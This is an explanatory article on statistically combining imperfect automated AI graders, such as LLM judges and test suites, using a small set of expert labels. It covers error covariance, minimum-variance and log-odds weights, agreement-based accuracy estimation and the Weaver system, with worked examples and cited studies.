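# Combining imperfect AI graders using a few expert labels

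## Several imperfect graders and few expert labels

Researchers and companies often score the output of AI systems automatically, for example by running a test suite on code that a model wrote or by having a second language model grade an answer. These scores cost little, but they contain errors that differ from one automatic scorer to the next. Human experts are usually more reliable but far slower, so they judge only a small part of the output. Statistical methods can combine the two by using the expert judgments to determine how much weight each automatic score gets, then using the weighted scores to grade the rest.

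Suppose an AI system has given 10,000 answers, 6,000 to questions about software and 4,000 to questions about biology. Three automated graders, A, B and C, mark every answer from 0 to 100. The budget covers expert checks of 100 answers.

A *grader* is any automated evaluator that scores an AI output, also called an LLM judge, autorater, verifier or reward model in the research literature. An *expert label* is a trusted human judgment of one case, and it counts as the truth unless stated otherwise. The 100 answers with both grader scores and expert labels are the *labelled set*, and the 10,000 answers to be scored are the *target cases*. A *region* is a group of cases of one kind, such as software answers, biology answers, cases of one difficulty level, or all the answers one model wrote. *Label coverage* is how the labelled set's mix of regions compares with that of the target cases. Here,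 60 software labels and 40 biology labels would match the target mix, while a split of 95 and 5 would have too few biology labels.

A *combined score* is a weighted sum of the graders' scores, possibly with a constant added, such as 0.5 × A + 0.2 × B + 0.3 × C − 4. In *Quantitative LLM Judges*, Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025) used least squares to fit the weights and constant to human scores, with a penalty on large weights. Their inputs were one grader's score and a numerical summary of its written comments. They considered the fit necessary because language models learn from general text, so their scores aren't calibrated for any particular domain.

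### Bias and noise

Suppose grader A scores software answers 12 points too high on average and biology answers 2 points too high, and its average error over all 10,000 target cases is +8 points. A's error on any one answer has three parts: a constant bias of +8, a regional bias of +4 in software or −6 in biology, and noise. Noise is the remaining error, which varies from answer to answer and averages to zero within each region. If A gives 77 to a software answer that deserves 60, the error of 17 points consists of 8 points of constant bias, 4 of regional bias and 5 of noise.

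METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured such biases in software. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues that grades solutions with automated tests. Four maintainers from three of the software projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes and said whether they would merge each one. The tests' pass rate was on average 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers', but the gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Subtracting 24.2 points from every project's score would therefore leave pytest almost 19 points too high. Differences between reviewers may explain part of this spread, because Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, and a strict reviewer widens the gap just as a lenient test does.

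The prompt can bias a language-model grader. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), when most of the examples in the prompt were acceptances, the grader's acceptance rate was 20 to 30 percentage points above the human consensus. When the examples were equally skewed towards rejection, its acceptance rate stayed at the consensus level. The size of a bias can also vary with the kind of task. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) reports that claims about majority opinion lowered the scores given by one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, by about 2 points on two reasoning benchmarks and about 1.2 on tests of knowledge, against a baseline average of 5.84.

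### Errors that move together

Subtracting each grader's average error removes its bias, but the noise that remains across several graders still has a structure. The table gives invented values of these remaining errors for four software answers.

| Answer | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6 | +6 | +6 |
| 2 | +2 | −2 | −6 |
| 3 | −2 | +2 | −6 |
| 4 | −6 | −6 | +6 |
| Variance | 20 | 20 | 36 |

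The *variance* is the average of the squared errors. Its square root, the standard deviation, gives the typical size of an error, which is about 4.5 points for A and B and 6 for C. The *covariance* of two graders is the average of the products of their errors. It is (36 − 4 − 4 + 36) / 4 = 16 for A and B, which is positive because their larger errors are in the same direction. The products for A and C cancel, so their covariance is 0. *Correlation* is covariance divided by both standard deviations, which puts it on a scale from −1 to 1. It is 0.8 for A and B and 0 for A and C.

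C is the worst of the three graders, but averaging A with C works better than averaging A with B. The average of A and B has errors of 6, 0, 0 and −6, with a variance of 18, which is barely better than A alone. The average of A and C has errors of 6, −2, −4 and 0, with a variance of 14. Good weights therefore depend on the whole *error covariance*, the table of every grader's variance and every pair's covariance. Regional biases also enter this table unless the regions are separated. A's biases of +4 and −6 would add 24 to its variance (0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 36), and another grader with the same biases would look strongly correlated with A.

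In practice the correlations are large. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each labeled by 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A panel of *k* graders with an average correlation *r* is equivalent to about *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent votes, here 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or 2.2. All nine models were wrong together on 51 questions, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the questions, and the best single model on 71.8%. However, Kohli took a third of the questions from those that divided people most, and for such questions the majority human label is an unreliable answer key.

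### Single cases and averages

People use combined scores for two purposes. One is to judge each case, such as whether an answer may go to a customer or a code change may go into the product. The other is to estimate an average over many cases, such as a model's accuracy on all 10,000 questions.

A constant bias does no harm to either job once it has been measured and subtracted. Noise remains, and it matters much more for judging a single answer than for estimating an average. For example, a grader D might have a constant bias of 8 points and noise with a standard deviation of 20. A mark of 70 from D then suggests a quality of about 62, give or take 20, which is close to useless for a decision on that one answer. Over 10,000 answers, the noise in the average shrinks to 20 / √10,000 = 0.2 points, so if the bias were known, D would give the average almost exactly. If the bias has to be estimated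 from 100 labels, it has an uncertainty of 20 / √100 = 2 points, which limits the precision of the estimated average.

A grader that is right on most answers can still rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose model X answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and model Y answers 680, and a grader's only mistakes are passing 50 of Y's wrong answers. The grader is right on 97.5% of the 2,000 answers, but it puts Y ahead by 730 to 700.

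*From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024), a study of mathematical reasoning, found that language-model graders were more dependable for choosing between models than for judging single answers. Newer evidence suggests that this depends on the grader. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five language models re-judge 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. They measured agreement on single comparisons by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 0.30 and 0.27, yet each ranked the nine AI systems nearly as the voters had, with two of the 36 pairs in the wrong order. GPT-6 Luna did badly on both measures, with a kappa of 0.05 and 15 pairs in the wrong order. Two larger Claude models, with kappas of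 about 0.2, got six pairs wrong. Han and Kim had predicted that rankings would mostly stay the same when the grader changed, but their data did not support this.

Pass/fail marks need a different correction because their bias changes with the model's accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a grader that passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If half of a model's answers are correct, the grader passes 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 60% of them, which overstates the model's accuracy. If 90% are correct, it passes 84%, which understates it. Subtracting 0.3 from the pass rate and dividing by 0.6, the difference between the grader's two pass rates, recovers the true accuracy in both cases. The grader's two error rates can be estimated from a set of human labels. The correction fails for a grader that passes everything, because its pass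 rate is 100% whatever the model's true accuracy.

### What a fit to expert labels assumes

Anyone who fits weights to labels assumes that the experts are right, that there are enough labels, and that the labelled cases resemble the target cases.

Experts often disagree, so they cannot all be right. In GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations, experts compared pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, found that two experts agreed 70.8% of the time, and that their automated grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time. METR tested its maintainers with 47 human-written patches that the projects had really merged at the time, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. (METR rescaled the maintainers' pass rates for this, and the gaps given earlier are the rescaled ones.)

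People who assess scientific work also disagree. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of annotators assessed 908 comments from reviews of scientific papers. They agreed on whether a comment was correct in 85.8% of cases, but kappa was only 0.28 because most comments were judged correct, so chance alone would have produced much of the agreement. They agreed on how significant a comment was in 59.9% of cases. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), a small lung-cancer study, two experts rated the same analyses. Their ratings differed by 0.67 points on average, more than the 0.39-point effect under study.

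How much experts agree depends largely on what they have to decide. Human raters in *MKA* (2026) agreed 99.8% of the time on narrow pass/fail criteria. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), two domain experts applied written standards, and their agreement was 0.83 on one standard and 0.69 on another, on a scale that, like kappa, corrects for chance. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports a business case on which annotators with different marking schemes gave scores from 0% to 100%.

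The effect on a fitted weight depends on the type of expert error. If the experts' errors are random and unrelated to the graders' errors, a least-squares weight on a numerical score stays right on average but varies more from one labelled set to the next. The error in the average of A and C has a variance of 14. Label noise with a variance of 16 raises the apparent error variance to 30, so the fit needs about 2.1 times as many labels (30 / 14) for the same precision. With pass/fail labels, the weights also shrink. If experts flip 10% of the labels at random, every least-squares weight falls to 80% of its proper size, while the ratios between the weights stay the same.

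Errors that experts share with a grader are worse than errors they don't share. If the experts and the grader both favor confident writing, the grader gets too much weight, and collecting more labels of the same kind will not fix this.

Label noise also looks like an error shared by all the graders, because every grader is compared with the same faulty label. With a noise variance of 16, the errors of A and C would have a measured covariance of 16 and a correlation of 0.37, even though their true covariance is 0. Three of Han and Kim's graders all disagreed with the human vote on 15.8% of comparisons, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. Each comparison had only one user's vote, so Han and Kim could not tell whether the graders shared a bias or the voter was unusual.

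Some questions have no single correct answer. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, treat disagreement over how often a name occurs in a document as noise, but disagreement over what counts as sexist language as information about the people who answer. On questions like the second, grader weights fitted to one expert's labels reproduce that expert's taste. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, similarly separates real disagreement among experts, which more labels cannot reduce, from a grader's lack of information, which they can.

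Labels are scarce because expert time is expensive. A first review of one GDPval deliverable took an expert 109 minutes on average and cost $86 at median wages, though people with that much experience probably cost more. At that rate, 100 labels would take about 180 hours and cost $8,600, and labelling all 10,000 answers would take about 18,000 hours and cost $860,000. *Metric Match* (2026) cites a figure of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 TikTok comments for $28, about a tenth of a cent each, while non-expert crowd workers cost $416 for 5,000 comments, about eight cents each.

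The assumption that labelled cases resemble target cases fails easily, because a grader's accuracy can vary with the criterion, the model being graded and the subject. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the strongest single grader of whether a summary stayed true to its source, and one of the weakest on whether the summary was complete. The GDPval grader, which runs on an OpenAI model, agreed less well with experts on the work of capable OpenAI models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that a correction that fits one model's answers may not fit another's, so an estimated difference between two models is less reliable than either estimate alone. Grader A's bias also varies by subject. With 95 software labels and 5 biology labels, its average bias would appear to be 11.5 points, when over the target cases it is 8.

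## The best linear weights when the graders' errors are known

The equal average of graders A and C had an error variance of 14, compared with 20 for A alone, and other weights reduce it further. When the full error covariance is known, a formula from economic forecasting gives the weights with the smallest error variance. Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and based the weights on each set's past errors. The combination could have a smaller mean squared error than either set alone. Expert labels reveal AI graders' errors, just as actual outcomes reveal forecasters' errors. In practice people have to estimate the covariance from those labels, which adds error, but this section treats it as known.

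### Minimum-variance weights

Suppose each grader's score is the answer's true quality plus an error that averages zero. If the weights sum to one, as 0.7 and 0.3 do, the weighted shares of quality add up to the true quality, so the combined score is the true quality plus the weighted sum of the errors. Granger (2001), looking back on the 1969 paper, explained that the weights were restricted in this way so that a combination of unbiased forecasts would also be unbiased. The best of these weights are the ones that give the weighted sum of errors the smallest variance.

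At the best weights, the combined error has the same covariance with every grader's error. If it had a higher covariance with A's error than with C's, moving a little weight from A to C would reduce the variance. Write *S* for the error covariance, *w* for the column of weights and **1** for a column of ones. The product *Sw* lists the combined error's covariance with each grader, so all its entries must be equal. Solving for *w* and scaling the weights to sum to one gives

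*w* = *S*⁻¹**1** / (**1**′*S*⁻¹**1**)

where *S*⁻¹ is the inverse of *S*, and **1**′ is the column of ones turned into a row, which adds up the entries that follow it. The combined score's error variance is 1 / (**1**′*S*⁻¹**1**).

For graders A, B and C, the variances were 20, 20 and 36, and the only nonzero covariance was 16, between A and B. The best weights are proportional to the numbers *a*, *b* and *c* that satisfy 20*a* + 16*b* = 1, 16*a* + 20*b* = 1 and 36*c* = 1. All three are 1/36, so each grader gets a weight of 1/3, and the combined variance is 1 / (3/36) = 12. C makes the largest errors but gets as much weight as A or B, because A and B make largely the same errors. Weights based on the variances alone would be 0.39, 0.39 and 0.22, with a combined variance of 12.7.

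This formula is called *generalised least squares*, a method for estimating an unknown quantity from measurements whose errors differ in size or are correlated. It gives the smallest variance of any weighted sum that is right on average whatever the true quality, even if the errors don't follow a bell curve. Ordinary least squares would take the plain average of the scores, which is also the best choice when all graders have the same error variance and all pairs have the same error covariance.

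With two graders, the weight on the first is

(variance of the second − covariance) / (sum of the variances − 2 × covariance).

If grader E has an error variance of 1 and grader F has an error variance of 4, their errors have standard deviations of 1 and 2, so the covariance of the errors is twice their correlation.

| Error correlation | Weight on E | Weight on F | Variance with these weights | Variance with equal weights |
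|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | −0.25 | 0.88 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.57 | −0.57 | 0.54 | 2.15 |

In every row, equal weights are worse than using E alone. At a correlation of 0.5, F's score adds no information about the answer beyond E's, because F's errors are E's errors plus unrelated noise. Above 0.5, F becomes useful again, but with a negative weight.

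### Why a negative weight can be right

At a correlation of 0.75, F tends to err in the same direction as E, but by more. When E is 2 points too high, F is on average 3 points too high, so the gap between their scores helps estimate E's error. If F's score is above E's, the true quality is probably below both.

The combined score 1.25 × E − 0.25 × F equals E − 0.25 × (F − E), which moves E's score away from F's by a quarter of the gap. If an answer deserves 60, and E gives it 62 and F gives it 63, the combined score is 61.75, which is closer to the truth than either score. A weighted average with only positive weights would stay between 62 and 63. The correction is only a quarter of the gap because much of the gap comes from F's own noise, which is unrelated to E's error.

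A shared bias towards some feature of the answer can produce this pattern. Suppose two graders both reward long answers, and the second adds twice as many points for length as the first. If they have no other errors, twice the first score minus the second gives the true quality. The second grader is the worse judge of quality, but its score is still useful because the difference between the two scores is the number of points the first grader added for length.

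*Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) shows that the less accurate of two forecasts gets a negative weight when the correlation between their errors is higher than the smaller error standard deviation divided by the larger. For E and F, this ratio is 1/2. Negative weights therefore require a positive correlation, and they are common among forecasts that tend to be too high or too low together.

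*A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) notes that most studies of combined forecasts require weights that are non-negative and sum to one. A practical reason to exclude negative weights is that their benefit depends on the errors staying correlated in the same way. If an update to F removed its correlation with E, combining them with weights of 1.25 and −0.25 would give a variance of 1.81, much worse than E alone. But setting every negative weight to zero can be too strict. In forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, Radchenko and colleagues found many cases where a lower limit other than zero worked better, and even a small relaxation could improve forecasts by more than 10%.

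### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that each grader's bias has already been subtracted. Any remaining bias enters the combined score multiplied by that grader's weight. If E and F both score 8 points too high, so does every combination whose weights sum to one. If only F scores 8 points too high, weights of 1.25 on E and −0.25 on F make the combined score 2 points too low.

It also assumes that one error covariance holds for all the target cases. Suppose half the cases are software answers, where grader E's errors have a variance of 1 and grader F's have a variance of 4, and half are biology answers, where the variances are swapped. If the two graders' errors are uncorrelated, each grader has an overall variance of 2.5, so a single set of weights would be 0.5 and 0.5, with a combined variance of 1.25. Using separate weights for software and biology, with 0.8 on the better grader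 and 0.2 on the other, reduces the combined variance to 0.8.

A third assumption is that variance is the right measure of error. One error of 10 points adds as much to the variance as a hundred errors of 1 point. Someone who only needs to know whether an answer is above a pass mark may prefer different weights.

Finally, *S* must have an inverse, which it lacks if two graders always make identical errors. In that case any split of weight between them gives the same result, so one can be dropped. Near-duplicates are more troublesome because a small mistake in measuring their errors can turn a large positive weight into a negative one. For example, if two graders' errors have a correlation of 0.95 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.1, the first grader gets a weight of 1.38. If the second standard deviation is 0.9 instead, the first grader gets −0.45. Clemen and Winkler (1986) warned that covariances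 estimated from data are unstable without large samples, especially when the correlations are high.

The same thing happened with language-model graders. Kohli measured the gap between the accuracy of the panel's majority vote and the accuracy that nine independent graders would have had, then tried to close it with weights based on the inverse of the measured correlations. These weights closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench, a benchmark of paired answers with known preferences, but did worse than the majority vote on AlphaNLI, a test of choosing the more plausible explanation. Weighting each grader by its accuracy was more stable but gained only 0.2 percentage points on the main set of questions.

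### How quickly extra graders stop helping

Suppose *k* graders each have an error variance *v*, and every pair has the same correlation *r*. The best weights are then equal. Each grader's error can be thought of as a part shared by all the graders, with variance *rv*, and a separate part, with variance (1 − *r*)*v*. Averaging leaves the shared part as it is and divides the variance of the separate part by *k*:

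variance of the average = *rv* + (1 − *r*)*v* / *k* = *v* × (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

An average of *n* independent graders would have a variance of *v* / *n*. Setting the two equal gives the formula already used for Kohli's panel, *n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the *effective number of graders*. For nine graders with a correlation of 0.5, *n* is 9 / 5 = 1.8.

| Number of graders | Effective number at *r* = 0.2 | Effective number at *r* = 0.5 |
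|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

The effective number of graders can't exceed 1 / *r*, however many are added. This limit is 5 in the middle column and 2 in the last. Kohli checked the formula on every smaller panel that could be formed from the nine language models, and the results followed it closely. Panels of five models were worth 1.96 independent models on average, not far below the full panel's 2.2. At the full panel's average correlation of 0.39, no number of similar models could be worth more than about 2.6 independent ones.

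Correlations can be higher still among the strongest models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models which of two answers was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs from RewardBench, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.41 independent graders. The correlation is uncertain because the models made few errors, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.68.

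Using graders from different companies may not help much. On the same pairs, strong models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs of graders were also from different companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60.

Mixing strong and weak models reduced the correlation. Hossain and colleagues found that it averaged only 0.07 between a strong model and a small open-weight one, which anyone can download and run. Adding five small models to six strong ones raised the effective number from 1.88 to 3.83.

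A higher effective number doesn't guarantee better decisions, because it measures how much the graders' errors overlap, while accuracy also depends on how often they err. On RewardBench, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3% with an effective number of only 1.41. On 300 pairs about safety, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% to 68.0%. These majority votes gave every model the same weight, so they don't show how well the mixed panel would do with weights that favored its stronger members.

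Ignoring the correlation also makes a comparison look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues had ten graders (five small models with two prompts each) vote on samples of 100 pairs. They tested each sample twice, first treating the 1,000 votes as independent observations and then treating each pair as one observation. In up to 28% of the samples, only the first test found a significant difference between the two sides.

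### Weights that don't have to sum to one

Minimum-variance weights assume that a grader's score rises by one point, on average, when true quality rises by one point. Some graders' scores rise by more or less than that. Suppose grader G's score is 40 plus half the true quality, so its scores range from 40 to 90. An answer that deserves 20 gets 50, which is 30 points too high, while one that deserves 80 gets 80. Subtracting G's average error can't fix both. The right correction is 2 × G − 80, which has a weight of 2 and a constant of −80.

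A regression of expert labels on the graders' scores can find such weights if they are not forced to sum to one. Granger and Ramanathan (1984), in *Improved methods of combining forecasts*, recommended this approach with a constant included. In forecasts of quarterly hog prices, it did better than weights forced to sum to one, including on data not used in the fit. Sahoo and colleagues also used this kind of regression to fit human scores.

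Free weights differ from minimum-variance weights even if every grader uses the scale correctly. If the errors are unrelated to true quality, the regression weights are the minimum-variance weights multiplied by

variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + error variance of the combined score).

The constant is the remaining weight times the average quality of the labelled cases. For uncorrelated graders E and F, the combined error variance is 0.8. If true quality has a variance of 3.2 and an average of 60, the factor is 3.2 / (3.2 + 0.8) = 0.8. The weights then fall from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.64 and 0.16, and the constant is 0.2 × 60 = 12. This moves every combined score a fifth of the way towards 60. Very high scores are more likely to contain positive errors, and very low scores negative ones, so this reduces the mean squared error from 0.8 to 0.64.

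Regression weights are therefore better for judging single cases from the same mix as the labelled set, but they can mislead on a different mix, such as the answers of a new and better model. If that model's answers deserve 65 on average, the regression gives them an average of 64, because it still moves every score towards the old average of 60. Weights that sum to one would give an average of 65, as long as the graders' biases stay the same. This makes them safer for comparing models of different quality, once any grader like G is on the right scale.

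A restriction also leaves fewer numbers to estimate. With three graders, a free regression estimates three weights and a constant, but requiring the weights to sum to one and dropping the constant leaves only two numbers. Replying to Granger and Ramanathan, Clemen (1986) argued in *Linear constraints and the efficiency of combined forecasts* that restrictions can therefore improve predictions even if they aren't exactly true, and found small gains from them in forecasts of gross national product. The two results don't conflict, because a restriction helps when the error it introduces is smaller than the estimation error it removes.

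### Pass/fail verdicts

When graders only pass or fail an answer, there is a different formula for the best weights. Suppose a grader is right with probability *p*, whether the answer is good or bad. Its pass verdict is then *p* / (1 − *p*) times as likely for a good answer as for a bad one, and its fail verdict is the reverse. If the graders' errors are independent for good answers and for bad ones, these ratios can be multiplied together. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each grader's weight is

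log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

known as the *log-odds* of being right. The weight counts as positive for a pass and negative for a fail. If good and bad answers are equally common, the answer is more likely to be good when the sum is above zero. No other rule makes fewer mistakes under these assumptions. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, stated the rule for groups of people making a joint decision. Berend and Kontorovich (2015), in *A Finite Sample Analysis of the Naive Bayes Classifier*, trace it back to work on hypothesis testing from 1933.

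Log-odds weights strongly favor very accurate graders. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) gives an example with five voters who are right 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90% of the time. Their weights are 0.41, 0.41, 0.41, 0.85 and 2.2, so the best voter outweighs the other four together. The weighted vote therefore always matches that voter and is right 90% of the time, compared with 82% for a simple majority. If all the voters were equally accurate, their weights would be equal and the rule would be an ordinary majority vote.

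A grader that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one that is usually wrong gets a negative weight. A grader that is right only 20% of the time is as informative as one that is right 80% of the time, because its verdicts can be reversed, so its weight is −1.39 instead of 1.39. If the other two graders are each right 60% of the time, a simple majority of all three is right in only 46% of cases. Dropping the bad grader and settling ties with a coin toss raises this to 60%. The log-odds rule reverses the bad grader's verdict and is right in 80% of cases.

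A grader could be this consistently wrong if, for example, a programming error swapped its pass and fail marks. But with few labels, a grader that is better than chance can look worse than chance. One that is right 60% of the time will be right on fewer than five of ten labelled cases about one time in six, and its fitted weight would then have the wrong sign.

Two of the assumptions are easy to relax. If good answers are more common than bad ones, the sum also includes the logarithm of the ratio of good to bad answers. When 80% of answers are good, this adds log 4, or 1.39, so an answer is still probably good after a single fail from a grader that is right 70% of the time (−0.85). If a grader is more accurate on good answers than on bad ones, its pass and fail verdicts need separate weights. The grader in the earlier example passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so a pass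 adds log(0.9 / 0.3) = 1.10, while a fail adds log(0.1 / 0.7) = −1.95. Its fail verdict counts for almost twice as much as its pass verdict because it rarely fails a correct answer.

The weights depend more on the assumption that graders make errors independently. Suppose two graders are right 70% of the time and always give the same verdict, and a third is right 80% of the time. The two copies have a combined weight of 1.69, more than the third grader's 1.39, so the panel always gives their verdict and is right only 70% of the time, less often than the third grader alone. Real graders aren't perfect copies, but their shared errors have a similar effect. On the 319 questions where all nine of Kohli's models gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent graders with the same individual accuracies would have been right more than 99.9% of the time when they all agreed.

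## Weights inferred from agreement between graders

If graders make errors independently, two accurate graders agree more often than two inaccurate ones, so the rates of agreement are enough to estimate each grader's accuracy. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates observers' error rates in this way. The method needs no expert labels, but its estimates are unreliable when graders agree because they make the same mistakes.

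### Recovering accuracies without labels

Suppose three graders pass or fail a large number of answers, half of them good and half bad, and each grader is as accurate on good answers as on bad ones. A pass counts as +1 and a fail as −1. The product of two graders' votes on an answer is +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree.

| Graders | Average product of votes | Share of answers on which they agree |
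|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.48 | 74% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.32 | 66% |
| 2 and 3 | 0.24 | 62% |

For a grader that is right with probability *p*, let *a* = 2*p* − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. If two graders make errors independently, the average product of their votes is the product of their *a* values. The table therefore gives three equations with three unknowns:

*a*₁*a*₂ = 0.48, *a*₁*a*₃ = 0.32, *a*₂*a*₃ = 0.24

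Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives *a*₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. So *a*₁ is 0.8, and grader 1 is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 0.6 and 0.4 for the other two graders, so they are right 80% and 70% of the time. The log-odds formula then turns these accuracies into weights.

The equations have another solution, with *a* values of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4. Graders that were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree with each other exactly as often as these three do. Choosing between the solutions requires an outside assumption, usually that most graders are better than chance.

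This ambiguity arises with pass/fail votes. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, proved that it disappears for questions with three or more possible answers if errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong answers. Wrong votes are then split among several answers, which makes agreement on the truth distinguishable from agreement on a mistake.

With more than three graders there are more equations than unknowns, and in a limited sample no set of accuracies fits them all exactly. Dawid and Skene's method handles this with *expectation maximisation* (EM). It starts with a guess at each grader's accuracy, such as 60%, and uses it to calculate the probability that each answer is good. If two graders pass an answer and one fails it, that probability is 60%. It then recalculates each grader's accuracy from these probabilities, crediting the two that passed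 the answer with 0.6 of a correct verdict and the one that failed it with 0.4. Graders that often agree with the others get higher accuracy estimates, so their votes count for more in the next round. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

### Why shared errors look like accuracy

Now suppose graders 2 and 3 share some of their errors. They are still right 80% and 70% of the time, but both are wrong on 12% of the answers instead of the 6% expected if their errors were independent. The average product of their votes rises from 0.24 to 0.48, while the other two averages stay the same.

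The calculation for grader 1 becomes 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.48 = 0.32, which corresponds to an accuracy of 78%. The estimates for graders 2 and 3 are 92% and 78%. Grader 1, the best of the three, now ranks below grader 2 and level with grader 3, the worst, because the calculation attributes the extra agreement between graders 2 and 3 to accuracy.

These numbers give log-odds weights of 1.28, 2.50 and 1.28. Any two graders together outweigh the third, so the combination is a simple majority vote. If grader 1's errors are independent of the others', this vote is right 85% of the time, compared with 90% for grader 1 alone.

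The votes alone don't show that the graders share errors, because independent graders with accuracies of 78%, 92% and 78% would produce exactly the same three averages. A fourth grader helps a little, because four graders form six pairs but have only four accuracies. Shared errors therefore usually produce a set of six averages that independent graders could not. This shows that some graders share errors, but not which ones. For example, if the fourth grader is right 75% of the time and errs independently of the others, two explanations fit the votes equally well.

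| Pair that shares errors | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Grader 3 | Grader 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 90% | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| 1 and 4 | 78% | 92% | 78% | 68% |

Each of the 16 possible patterns of four votes is equally common under both explanations, so even an unlimited number of unlabelled answers would not be enough to identify the best grader.

Graders can share errors even without similar training if some answers are harder to judge than others. Suppose three graders are each right 95% of the time on an easy half of the answers and 65% of the time on a hard half. Their overall accuracy is 80%. If their errors were independent across all answers, the product of two graders' votes would average 0.36. If their errors are independent only within each half, the average is (0.9² + 0.3²) / 2 = 0.45. Estimating accuracy from agreement would then give 84% for every grader instead of 80%.

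### Weaver

*Weak supervision* methods label data by combining many unreliable votes, such as those from crowd workers or from simple rules written by experts. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) adapted these methods to AI graders in a system called Weaver. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, wrote 100 responses to each question in four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Weaver then used the verdicts of 33 graders, some reward models and some prompted language models, to choose one response per question.

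Weaver estimates accuracies from equations like those for the three graders above, but gives each grader one accuracy on correct responses and another on incorrect ones. It looks for the accuracies that come closest to reproducing how often each pair of graders agrees and how often each grader passes a response. The responses it chose were right 87.7% of the time on average, compared with 68.4% for taking the first response and 72.2% for taking the most common final answer. Weaver came close to the limit of 91.9%, the share of questions for which at least one of the 100 responses was correct.

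Only part of this gain comes from the weights. A plain average of the same graders also improved on the most common answer. Weaver beat plain averages by 2.4 to 10.1 percentage points, depending on the benchmark and the set of graders.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues gave Weaver the correct answers to about 1% of the questions, or five to ten per benchmark. Each question had 100 responses, so this produced 500 to 1,000 labelled responses per benchmark. The labels are used to estimate the share of responses that are correct, which the equations require, and to set the score above which a reward model's rating counts as a pass. In this method, neither comes from agreement between graders. With a fixed cut-off of 0.5, the average result was 79.0%. Using labels for 1% of the questions raised it to 84.5% in the same test, 5% raised it to 87.5%, and further labels added nothing. The team had first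 removed reward models that ranked responses no better than chance on the benchmarks' training questions, which takes more labels.

Using the 1% to fit the graders' weights directly worked much worse than Weaver. Logistic regression, a standard way to predict pass/fail labels from scores, reached 70.5% on MATH500, a set of competition math problems, and 55.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Weaver reached 93.4% and 72.1%.

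Weaver assumes that graders' errors are independent given the true label, so it has no term for shared errors. It discards graders that pass or fail almost everything, which raised the average from 79.4% to 85.2% in one test and also weakened the dependence among the remaining graders. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional grader helped less than the last, which they attributed to biases that graders share on hard questions.

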